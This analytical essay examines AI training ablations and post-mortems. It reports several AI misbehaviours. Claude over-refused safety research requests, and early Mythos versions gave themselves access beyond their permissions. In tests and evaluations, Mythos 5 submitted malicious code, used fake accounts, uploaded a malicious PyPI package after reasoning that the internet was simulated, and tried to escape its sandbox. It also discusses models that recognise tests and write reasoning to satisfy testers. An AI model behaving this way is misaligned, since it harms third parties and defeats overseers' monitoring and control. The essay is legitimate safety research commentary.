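Comparing outputs for the same task was a good choice, because it rules out the possibility that some tasks produce both goblins and high scores. Still, an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the grader may have rewarded that playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a dull word and rescoring the answers, which needs no training. Whether the grader rewarded the word or the playfulness matters a lot for repairing the grader, but hardly matters for explaining the habit, since reinforcement learning would strengthen it either way.

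None of this explains why goblins also turned up for people who had not chosen Nerdy. To study that, OpenAI followed the rate of mentions through training, with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion:

$$\frac{p_N(t)}{p_N(0)} \approx \frac{p_O(t)}{p_O(0)}$$

where $p_N(t)$ is the rate with the prompt at point $t$ in training and $p_O(t)$ the rate without it. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt was present, so it concluded that the habit had probably transferred from there to everything else.

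The Nerdy prompt stayed the same throughout, so its wording alone can't explain why the rate with that prompt rose during training. The matching proportions are more ambiguous, because transfer would produce them, but so would any other part of training that made creature words more likely everywhere. The reward audit is evidence against that alternative but doesn't rule it out, since an audit of rewards would miss a cause that was not a reward.

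One such cause is data recycled from earlier models. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's outputs that mention goblins become supervised fine-tuning examples, which make the next model more likely to mention them. The company searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If those examples were responses to ordinary prompts, fine-tuning on them could have spread the habit without any transfer during reinforcement learning.

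OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but the results don't show which of these explanations is right. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but Nerdy had produced two thirds of them, so removing it would have reduced the total regardless of what had taught the model to use them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and settled for adding an instruction against goblins to the Codex prompt.

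The decisive run would repeat GPT-5.4's reinforcement learning from the same starting checkpoint, with the same Nerdy prompts, and remove only the Nerdy reward. If the rate of goblin mentions in responses without the Nerdy prompt then stayed at its starting level, the reward caused the spread. A second run could keep the reward and remove creature words from the supervised examples. OpenAI's fix removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even a successor that never mentioned goblins would not show how much each change contributed.

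These ablations would be relatively easy to score. Counting a word needs no judge model, and about 24,000 responses from each model would usually be enough to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. The obstacle is the cost of the reinforcement learning, and a company could reasonably decide that the goblin problem does not justify it.

Outside researchers have since run a controlled version of this. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on answers full of goblins. They trained each copy under one of 15 system prompts and then tested it under the others. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the larger model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts. With a playful mentor prompt, which resembles Nerdy,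 the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

Training a playful character barely affected the others, but this need not conflict with OpenAI's account. OpenAI's goblins were also concentrated in one personality, by a factor of 78. If the rate of goblin mentions doubles from 4% to 8% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it, both rates grow by the same proportion, but the gap in percentage points widens. At ChatGPT's scale, even the lower rate produces many mentions of goblins.

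Zhao and colleagues explain their results by supposing that a model has a default character that influences all its others. The closer a training prompt is to this default, the further the habit spreads beyond that prompt. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how confined the habit stayed to that prompt, averaged over goblins and three other behaviours, was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger.

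In an ablation relevant to the cause, Zhao and colleagues repeated the larger model's goblin training under the helpful-assistant prompt, but added a penalty for changing its behaviour when it had no system prompt. Mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.0%. This is good evidence that the habit spreads through changes to default behaviour, at least when small models learn it from examples. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the habit, so their work makes OpenAI's explanation of the transfer more plausible but does not test it. It also makes the recycled examples look more important, because training on goblin answers to ordinary prompts would change the default behaviour directly.

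### Graders that could read the reasoning

Many developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, so that the text stays useful for monitoring. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this rule by accident in some reinforcement learning runs, where the models that graded its systems could see the chain of thought along with the answer. OpenAI found the problem after building an automatic detector and running it over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes, or attempts at a task.

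With the flattery and the goblins, OpenAI was looking for the cause of an effect it had seen. This time it knew the possible cause and wanted to test whether it had any effect, which is much easier to do with an ablation because there is only one component to remove.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a non-profit group that works on AI safety. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is short for chain of thought) sets out what OpenAI compared:

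- **The graders.** OpenAI compared the scores of a grader that could see the reasoning with those of one that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions.
- **The checkpoints.** OpenAI has a score for how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor. It stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training.
- **A rerun.** OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Instant again, and the monitoring score was no different. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
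- **Deliberate exposure.** In separate experiments, OpenAI let graders see the reasoning on purpose and looked for changes in several properties of the text, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the amounts of training that OpenAI tried were not enough to change the properties.

The rerun is the strongest design in OpenAI's three post-mortems because it starts from a production recipe and removes the suspected component. OpenAI did not report doing this for the button reward or the Nerdy reward. The checkpoint comparison is weaker because other things that happen during the same stretch of training could offset a change.

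Unfortunately, the rerun covered Instant, which OpenAI built for quick replies, and not Thinking, which reasons at length and whose reasoning matters more for monitoring. Rerunning Thinking would probably have cost far more. The Instant result is some evidence about Thinking, but the two models differ in how much reinforcement learning they receive and perhaps in how their graders respond.

All the results were null. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the exposure probably had no substantial effect. It estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. The remaining 20% comes from effects the tests could have missed.

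### What a null result can rule out

A measured difference of zero rules out only differences large enough for the test to detect. If the standard error of the difference is $s$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $-2s$ to $+2s$, and the true effect could still be anywhere in that range. A null result therefore means little until someone states the smallest effect that would matter and compares it with $2s$.

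In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, comparing graders might not reveal it. Scoring more transcripts would only partly solve this, because the 3% depends on which instructions OpenAI happened to compare. Redwood suggests averaging over several versions of the instructions, with and without the reasoning, and dividing the average difference in reward by the standard deviation of reward during training. This would directly estimate how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

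The monitoring score is similarly insensitive to small effects. It multiplies the share of cases that a monitor correctly flags by the share that it correctly clears. If both shares are 90%, each measured on 1,000 test cases, the score is 0.81, with a standard error of about 0.012. If the exposure caused the monitor to miss one more case in every thousand, the score would fall by 0.0009, which is too little to detect. Retraining the model also adds seed noise, which extra test cases can't reduce. OpenAI has released part of the test suite for others to build on, although some of the tests rely on private data.

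Would such small effects matter? They might, because reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over and over. To get a sense of scale, let $f$ be the share of episodes with an exposed grader, $e$ the share of those in which the reasoning changes the score, and $T$ the total amount of reinforcement learning. Redwood assumes that a weak influence over a long run does about as much as a strong influence over a proportionally shorter one. The exposure is then equivalent to

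$$D = f \times e \times T$$

of training in which the reasoning alone decides the reward. This proportional rule is what theory predicts for the simplest training methods with small steps. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it, and adds that frontier developers probably know much more about whether it holds.

In Redwood's main example, a rare and worrying kind of statement appears in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, and the grader marks down only those. With $f = 1.5\%$ and $e = 0.1\%$, this affects $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ of all episodes, or 15 in a million. Redwood's review gives $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high. That figure is correct for another case in the review's notes, where the reasoning changes 1% of the exposed scores.

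The slip affects the argument. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking might have trained on ten trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, which gives $D = 1.5$ billion tokens in the 1% case and 150 million in the 0.1% case. Redwood finds it plausible that OpenAI's run, even after scaling down by $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, involved more reinforcement learning than almost any published research on how fast such training affects monitoring. But the scaled-down run for Redwood's main example is ten times smaller, so that comparison is less secure. Small effects remain possible, but the case for worrying about the rarest ones is weaker than it appears in the review.

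OpenAI's deliberate-exposure experiments are the best answer to this worry because they measure the effect of scale instead of guessing at it. If a larger amount of exposure leaves a property of the reasoning unchanged, a smaller amount probably does too. Redwood accepts this for the properties OpenAI measured, but objects that different properties may change at different speeds, and a rare kind of statement might be more sensitive than, say, the general tone of confidence. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments measuring rarer properties.

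Reading transcripts could also settle part of the question. If a statement appears in 0.1% of episodes, the chance of finding none in 3,000 random episodes is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. Finding no such statement in 3,000 transcripts from early in the affected training would therefore rule out Redwood's main example with 95% confidence. Redwood thinks OpenAI's staff, or models that search for anomalies, may well have read enough transcripts to know. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered the example unlikely but could not share its reasons.

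In its first draft, Redwood complained that crucial information was missing. OpenAI then edited its post to answer all of Redwood's most important questions, which supports showing such work to outsiders before publication. OpenAI still withheld one important number, the total amount of reinforcement learning, $T$, because it is commercially sensitive. Without $T$, nobody outside the company can calculate $D$.

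How convincing the post-mortem is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds it very reasonable if the missing facts favour the company, and somewhat weaker if readers ignore every unsupported claim. Redwood says it would not be convincing at all to a reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood suspects this could affect the reasoning more than the accidental grading did. As with Gemini's teacher model, a rerun with the same supervised examples would leave any inherited effect in both models, so even a very precise comparison would not reveal it.

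### The exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic had reported a larger accident of the same kind a month before. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily itself and offered to a limited set of customers. A technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

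The 8% is more than five times OpenAI's 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but both figures measure exposure rather than its influence. In some of Anthropic's episodes, the reasoning reached a preference model, whose score might well depend on it. A script that only checks whether a program passes its tests would give the same score whatever the reasoning contained. $e$ could therefore be very different at the two companies, and neither has published it.

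Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. Its discussion of the error includes no comparison run like OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5.4 Instant. Admitting uncertainty is better than claiming there was no effect without testing for one, but the evidence is weaker for the larger of the two exposures. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 would not help, because both models had the error.

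The fact that the error affected only some kinds of task offers a cheaper approach. A reader of Redwood's commentary wondered whether the models' control over their reasoning text differs between the exposed tasks and software engineering. To turn this into a proper comparison, Anthropic could take an older model without the error and measure how much some property of the reasoning changed from the old model to the new one, first on exposed tasks and then on the rest. If $M$ is that property, the estimate is

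$$(M^{\text{new}}_{\text{exposed}} - M^{\text{old}}_{\text{exposed}}) - (M^{\text{new}}_{\text{other}} - M^{\text{old}}_{\text{other}})$$

Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected all tasks equally. It would also remove any effect of the error that had spread to the other tasks, and the goblin case suggests that this happens. A clear difference would therefore still be informative, but finding none would not show that the error had no effect.

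Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is critical of how long the error lasted. Anthropic had already found a separate and much smaller exposure in Opus 4.6, affecting fewer than one episode in 10,000, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that this should have prompted a wider check. It estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error, provided that the inspector knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. The chance that 100 random episodes include at least one exposed episode is

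$$1-(1-f)^{100}$$

which is over 99.9% for Anthropic's 8%, about 78% for OpenAI's 1.5% and at most 1% for the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

Redwood Research also proposes changing only the chain of thought in an episode and checking whether the reward changes, a test that works at any scale. This would detect exposure and also measure how much the chain of thought affects the reward, which neither company's account reports. Redwood thinks a process for catching such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

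In the same commentary, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning away from graders. OpenAI disclosed its error soon afterwards. Redwood's mistake was reasonable, since outsiders could not have known about the error before then.

Anthropic's risk report also includes brief post-mortems of two other faults. In one, Claude had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic showed that some features of a prompt's style raised the refusal rate, and traced this to an imbalance between two or more of its safety datasets. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Experiments that vary a prompt's style can identify what triggers a behaviour without any training, but they can't show which data caused the model to react that way. Retraining with the balance corrected can show this if nothing else changes,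 but the report gives no refusal rates from before or after the correction.

The other, more serious fault appeared in early versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using. These versions sometimes took drastic steps to get past an obstacle, such as giving themselves more access than they were permitted. Anthropic added new reinforcement learning tasks that tempt the model to behave this way and penalise it when it does. All the severe incidents the company observed came from versions that predated some of its most effective training changes. It believes a lack of training on such situations was an important cause, but says that badly built training tasks, which it was correcting separately, may also have contributed. As with Claude's blackmail, the success of the added training is weak evidence about the cause. Adding only the new tasks to one version's training and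 making only the repairs in another's would show how much of the improvement came from each.

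## What outsiders can check

Redwood Research read OpenAI's draft and put questions to the company, but most readers have only what a company publishes. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have been scoring companies' disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 specific disclosures they made, such as the hardware used for training or the main sources of licensed data. The team asked the companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using an AI agent to help find documents.

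The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven large developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, averaged 36. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, and how their models were used and what effects they had after release.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. If a new data source contains some of the test questions, adding it will raise the score, and an otherwise careful ablation will make it look as if the source taught the model a skill.

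The average fell partly because the indicators and the list of companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025 and that the team made several of them stricter. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Without them, the mean would have been about 49, nine points below 2024 instead of 17.

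Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost two under the same criteria, so stricter marking can hardly explain the larger losses. Mistral's drop may partly reflect that it had stopped writing its own report. The December 2025 edition is still the newest on the project's page.

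A company could score high without publishing ablations. Of the 34 indicators on how a company builds its model, 29 concern data and compute. Wan and colleagues say these cover the sources, processing and composition of the data, and the hardware, energy and allocation of the compute. Their descriptions mention no experiments that measure what an ingredient contributed.

A developer can document its training comparisons well and still score low on overall transparency. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 contain the best-documented comparisons of learning from rewards with learning from a teacher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which lists both models among those behind its scores, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26.

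### The best of fifty recipes

A company that publishes some ablations will rarely publish all of them, and the choice of which to publish can create an effect out of nothing. Suppose a team trains one model on each of 50 recipes that are in fact equally good. The scores will still differ by chance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the 50 will on average lie

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 50\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{49}\,dz \approx 2.25$$

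standard errors above the true score, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$.

If a team tested 50 equally good recipes, and identical runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the DataDecide experiments, the winning recipe would score about 4.5 points above the average through luck alone. The probability that at least one of the 50 would pass the usual significance threshold in the favourable direction is $1-0.975^{50}$, or 72%. The team could mislead both readers and itself by publishing an accurate chart of the winner's score and leaving out the other 49.

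In real searches, some recipes are usually better than others. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point and luck adds a standard deviation of 2 points to their scores, the top scorer of 50 will appear about five points better than average but really be about one point better, so the team will overstate its benefit about fivefold.

Readers could allow for this if they knew how many recipes the team had tried. The correction grows slowly with that number. If the team had tried 1,000 useless recipes, the best result would lie 3.24 standard errors above its true value. Almost any search a company could run would therefore be too small to produce an effect of five or six standard errors by chance, but it could produce a gain of a point or two on one benchmark.

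The other remedy is to confirm the result. A score combines the value of the recipe, the luck of that training run and the luck of the test. Testing the winning model on new questions removes the luck of the test but keeps the luck of the training run, because the model is the same. Training the recipe again with a new seed removes the luck of the run. A company that only wants to release the winning model can stop after the new questions, since that model is better whatever the reason, but anyone who wants to know whether the recipe works needs the new run.

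Few of the published studies did both. Microsoft AI came close when it retrained the finalists from its data-mixture search at a larger scale and found that the same mixture performed best. Chen and colleagues retrained larger models with their fixes, but their figure for the Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint is still the best of many attempts.

OpenAI tested its rewards for good traits on evaluations it had not built for that purpose, so the result is hard to dismiss as tuning to a test. However, it did not repeat the main training runs. DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction on two pairs of models, and the second pair partly serves as a replication of the first.

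### Rebuilding the experiment in the open

An outsider who can't see a company's failed runs can do the experiment on a different model. Fully open models make this much easier. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) released the checkpoints and recipes for Olmo 3, along with Dolci, the model's preference-tuning dataset, and OLMES, a suite of standard tests for measuring what changed. Google DeepMind used Olmo's prompts in its work on Gemini's habits, but the fullest use of the release so far has been to study Olmo itself.

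In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used these materials to investigate a safety problem. Preference tuning made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

Preference tuning makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, so it teaches whatever consistently differs between the two, including unintended differences. Goodfire traced part of the harmful compliance to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then changed the data and measured whether harmful compliance fell and whether the general improvement remained.

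Goodfire's method, predictive data debugging, uses the data to predict which behaviours preference tuning will strengthen or suppress, before the full run. It can therefore find behaviours that nobody thought to test for. For example, one cluster of examples made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. That behaviour is harmless, but OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o reached users because none of the required tests measured flattery. A method that starts from the data might have prompted OpenAI to test for it.

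Leon Bergen of Goodfire says that an open pipeline let the team change one component and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. Using the official checkpoint as the control saves a training run, but the comparison is fair only if rerunning the unmodified recipe produces a similar model, which anyone with enough GPUs can test.

Preference data also allow a cleaner swap than Google DeepMind's. Exchanging the labels on the suspect pairs changes only which response is marked as preferred, so every prompt and response stays in the dataset. If this reduces harmful compliance more than exchanging the labels on the same number of random pairs, the suspect pairs are a good place to intervene.

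Such results probably carry over to frontier models, at least in part. Olmo goes through the same broad training stages as commercial models, and a mechanism that appears in models from several developers is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's code. Open models have already proved useful for testing companies' claims. Jose and Stastny's replication on Llama supported Anthropic's account of how reward hacking spreads, while Golechha and colleagues' replication cast doubt on inoculation prompting as the remedy.

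Olmo differs from frontier models in serious ways, however. The pairs that weakened Olmo's refusals are in Dolci, and finding them doesn't show which examples are in OpenAI's or Anthropic's data. Frontier models also go through far more reinforcement learning on long tasks than Olmo, which rarely identified the opportunity for blackmail in Google DeepMind's test. The worst behaviour of frontier agents can take many hours to emerge, so a model that loses track of its task after one hour can't stand in for them. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

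The Olmo pipeline is fully open, but it doesn't include the training data of the teacher models that generated Olmo's supervised answers. An outsider can therefore trace a behavior back to those models but no further.

An effect found in Olmo is good evidence that a mechanism exists, but at best a rough guide to how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Someone who wants to know why a particular version of Claude misbehaved has to study that version.

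### Why newer Claude models behaved better

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated developer's project, then used fake accounts to press for its approval.

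AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, and both found that newer Claude models did this much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised they were being tested.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write that they cannot confidently credit alignment for the improvement and that they lack information about how Anthropic trained the models. "Dispute" is a slightly strong word for this, because they do not claim that recognition caused the improvement.

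For their main test, they built 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own simulations. In one, a capture-the-flag task, it counted any severely harmful act, such as faking an identity or planting a backdoor, and in another it counted attempts to break out of a sandbox.

| Model | AISI: delivers malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful act | Anthropic: tries to leave sandbox |
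|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

The gap between the first two columns is partly due to how they are defined, since faking an identity is an early step in an attack and delivering the code is the last. Anthropic also warns that the model running its scenarios tries to draw out bad behaviour.

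The older Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos 5 in all three tests. AISI's 8% figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before they finished. Still, much of what needs explaining is why Mythos 5 did so badly, not just why its successors did better.

These figures can overstate or understate how often a model would misbehave in real use. A model may attack people and systems more readily if it infers that they are simulated, but it may hold back if it infers that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

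Some arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose training changed nothing else, so that a newer model still attacks in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing and never attacks where it suspects a test. If it recognises the test in a share $r$ of runs, it attacks in

$$0.6 \times (1-r)$$

of them. To get down to the 1% that AISI measured for Opus 5, $r$ would have to be about 98%. For Mythos 5.1 it would have to be over 99%. Models can recognise a test without writing so in their reasoning, so this is possible. But recognition would have to be almost universal, and a mixture of recognition and better conduct seems more likely than recognition alone.

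The models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to register an email account. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that suspects it is being tested may also write reasons meant to satisfy the tester.

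### What Anthropic's training runs add

The best evidence for training comes from Anthropic's September assessment of the four incidents above, which happened in its own evaluations. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while insisting in its chain of thought that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

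Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some reinforcement learning tasks, which Anthropic calls alignment environments, meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. In one example, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The second version left these tasks out and added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

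Companies very rarely publish a comparison between a production model and a version with different safety training. Anthropic's comparison is a flawed ablation because the versions differed in both the penalty and the tasks, and Anthropic trained each version only once. Anthropic saw a small effect, reasonably noted that chance could produce one that size, and then proceeded as if there were no effect. This is the reverse of picking the best of 50 recipes, which risks mistaking chance for a real effect. Anthropic's tests were also poorly suited to detecting the effect because it was not closely tracking biased reasoning at the time.

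Anthropic later ran a more direct experiment, in which it trained a new branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using more alignment environments. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times. The average score was 5.2 at the shared checkpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new branch.

The shared starting point makes this much better evidence than a comparison of Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which differ in many ways. But each branch is a single run. Anthropic also built the 12 scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, and scenarios chosen because some models fail them will make a model that played no part in the selection look better by comparison. The size of this effect is unknown.

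The experiment also does not answer AISI's question, because the extra training tasks, like the tests, have no permitted solution. Practice on such tasks could teach a model to respect limits, or to notice when someone is checking whether it will. In the second case both organisations would be right, because training would have caused the improvement by teaching the model to recognise tests. The improvement might then disappear in real use, where tasks don't resemble the tests.

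Replaying real transcripts partly avoids this problem, because the systems in them were real. Anthropic took the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where the model committed to its plan, then had different models take the next turn. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them, which supports a real improvement. But in replays of another incident, Mythos 5.1 declined about three quarters of the time and Opus 5 almost never, while the much older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. A single turn after a long record of another model's actions is also a poor guide to what a model would do by itself over many hours.

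AISI ran a related experiment on its own incident. It edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received when it resumed the task, adding up to 16 clarifications that the developer was real and outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run. When AISI added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Experiments like this ablate what the model reads, so they need good access but no training. They can show which information changes a model's behaviour, but not which part of training made it so persistent.

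### A comparison that would settle it

Two things need to vary separately: the training and the model's belief that it is in a test. Let $Y(a,r)$ be the rate of attacks, where $a$ is 1 for the branch with extra alignment environments and 0 for the released Mythos 5, and $r$ is 1 if the model believes that someone is testing its alignment. The quantity in dispute is

$$Y(0,0)-Y(1,0)$$

the effect of the training on models that suspect nothing. If it is large, the training improved the model's conduct. If it is close to zero, and the new branch does better in ordinary tests only because it recognises more of them, AISI's worry is justified.

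It would be better to deliberately change whether the model believes it is being tested than to sort existing runs by whether it mentioned a test. Sorting takes less work but could mislead, because the runs that raise suspicion may be those with the most blatant traps, and a model might behave differently in them for that reason alone. Testers could tell the model in half the runs that this is an alignment test, and build the other half from records of real systems so that few models become suspicious. Researchers with access to a model's internals could also try to suppress the activity that accompanies suspicion, and check that the model could still do the task.

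Making a simulation convincing is the hard part. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so AISI excluded the model from its analysis of the original incident. The problem is smaller for Mythos 5, which seldom suspected an alignment test.

A first attempt would need no new training, because Anthropic has already trained the extra branch and AISI has the 100 exercises. The released model's attack rate is 60%, so a few hundred runs of each model would reveal any difference large enough to matter, though ruling out chance variation between training seeds would require training each branch a second time. The two organisations already shared transcripts and findings during the October investigation, and AISI has passed its transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for further review. Sharing an unreleased experimental model would go further,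 and Anthropic has been selective about access before. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

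## Why companies withhold ablations

A joint test of Mythos 5 and its more heavily trained branch would need little new work, but the companies and agencies involved would still have to decide whether to publish the result. Developers usually explain their silence about training as a general policy. OpenAI cited competition and safety in its GPT-4 report, and Microsoft AI cited both, plus privacy and law, when it declined to list its datasets. Neither was talking specifically about ablations. Readers have to use a company's general statements, its interests and, in Meta's case, internal documents that came out in court to infer why it withheld a given experiment.

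Some ablations are missing because the company never ran them, or ran them and nobody found time to write them up, not because it had a motive for withholding them. Google DeepMind's team, for example, said it generally did not run comprehensive ablations of its choices in its work on good traits in Gemini. Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld an ablation or never ran it.

### What a rival learns

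An ablation shows which choices in a training recipe matter, and by how much. This is often more useful to a rival than the recipe itself, which gives only one combination that works. A rival with different data, chips and software can't copy the whole recipe, so it needs to know which parts are worth adopting. For example, rivals can tell from Kimi K2's weights how many experts it has, but they need Moonshot's ablation to see how much compute those experts save.

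Published ablations also reveal failures that nobody can discover by examining a finished model. Microsoft AI trained two large models before it learned that its science-heavy data mixture was the worse one, and readers of its report learn this without paying for the runs. Each run took about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, by the rule of thumb for training compute. On chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second, that is 1.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly $3.8 million at $2 an hour.

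Knowing which training choices work may now be a large part of a leading company's advantage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies find better methods by running experiments, which need compute. Although Kaplan does not make this argument, his claims imply a reason to withhold ablations, because publishing them gives rivals results that they would otherwise have to use their own compute to get.

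In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss over time. He said the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs that commercial concern (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A loss curve shows how good OpenAI's base models are but reveals almost nothing about how the company made them. Ablations would reveal more about that, so the same concern should weigh more heavily against publishing them.

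The commercial reason to withhold ablations should be strongest for data, if the results of Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, hold for frontier models. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. At their largest budget, $10^{19}$ operations, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The study is a well-designed ablation of six years of progress, but it covers only public recipes and data, and its largest budget is ten million times smaller than that of a frontier run at $10^{26}$ operations. Still, the results suggest a commercial reason why companies' technical reports explain architecture much more readily than data.

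### How quickly the value fades

A result that saves compute today is worth less once everyone has found other ways to save it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, an efficiency gain of $g$ is equivalent to

$$t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln 6}$$

years of average progress. A gain of 1.3, which would please most research teams, comes to 53 days. Moonshot's gain of 1.69 from adding experts comes to about three and a half months.

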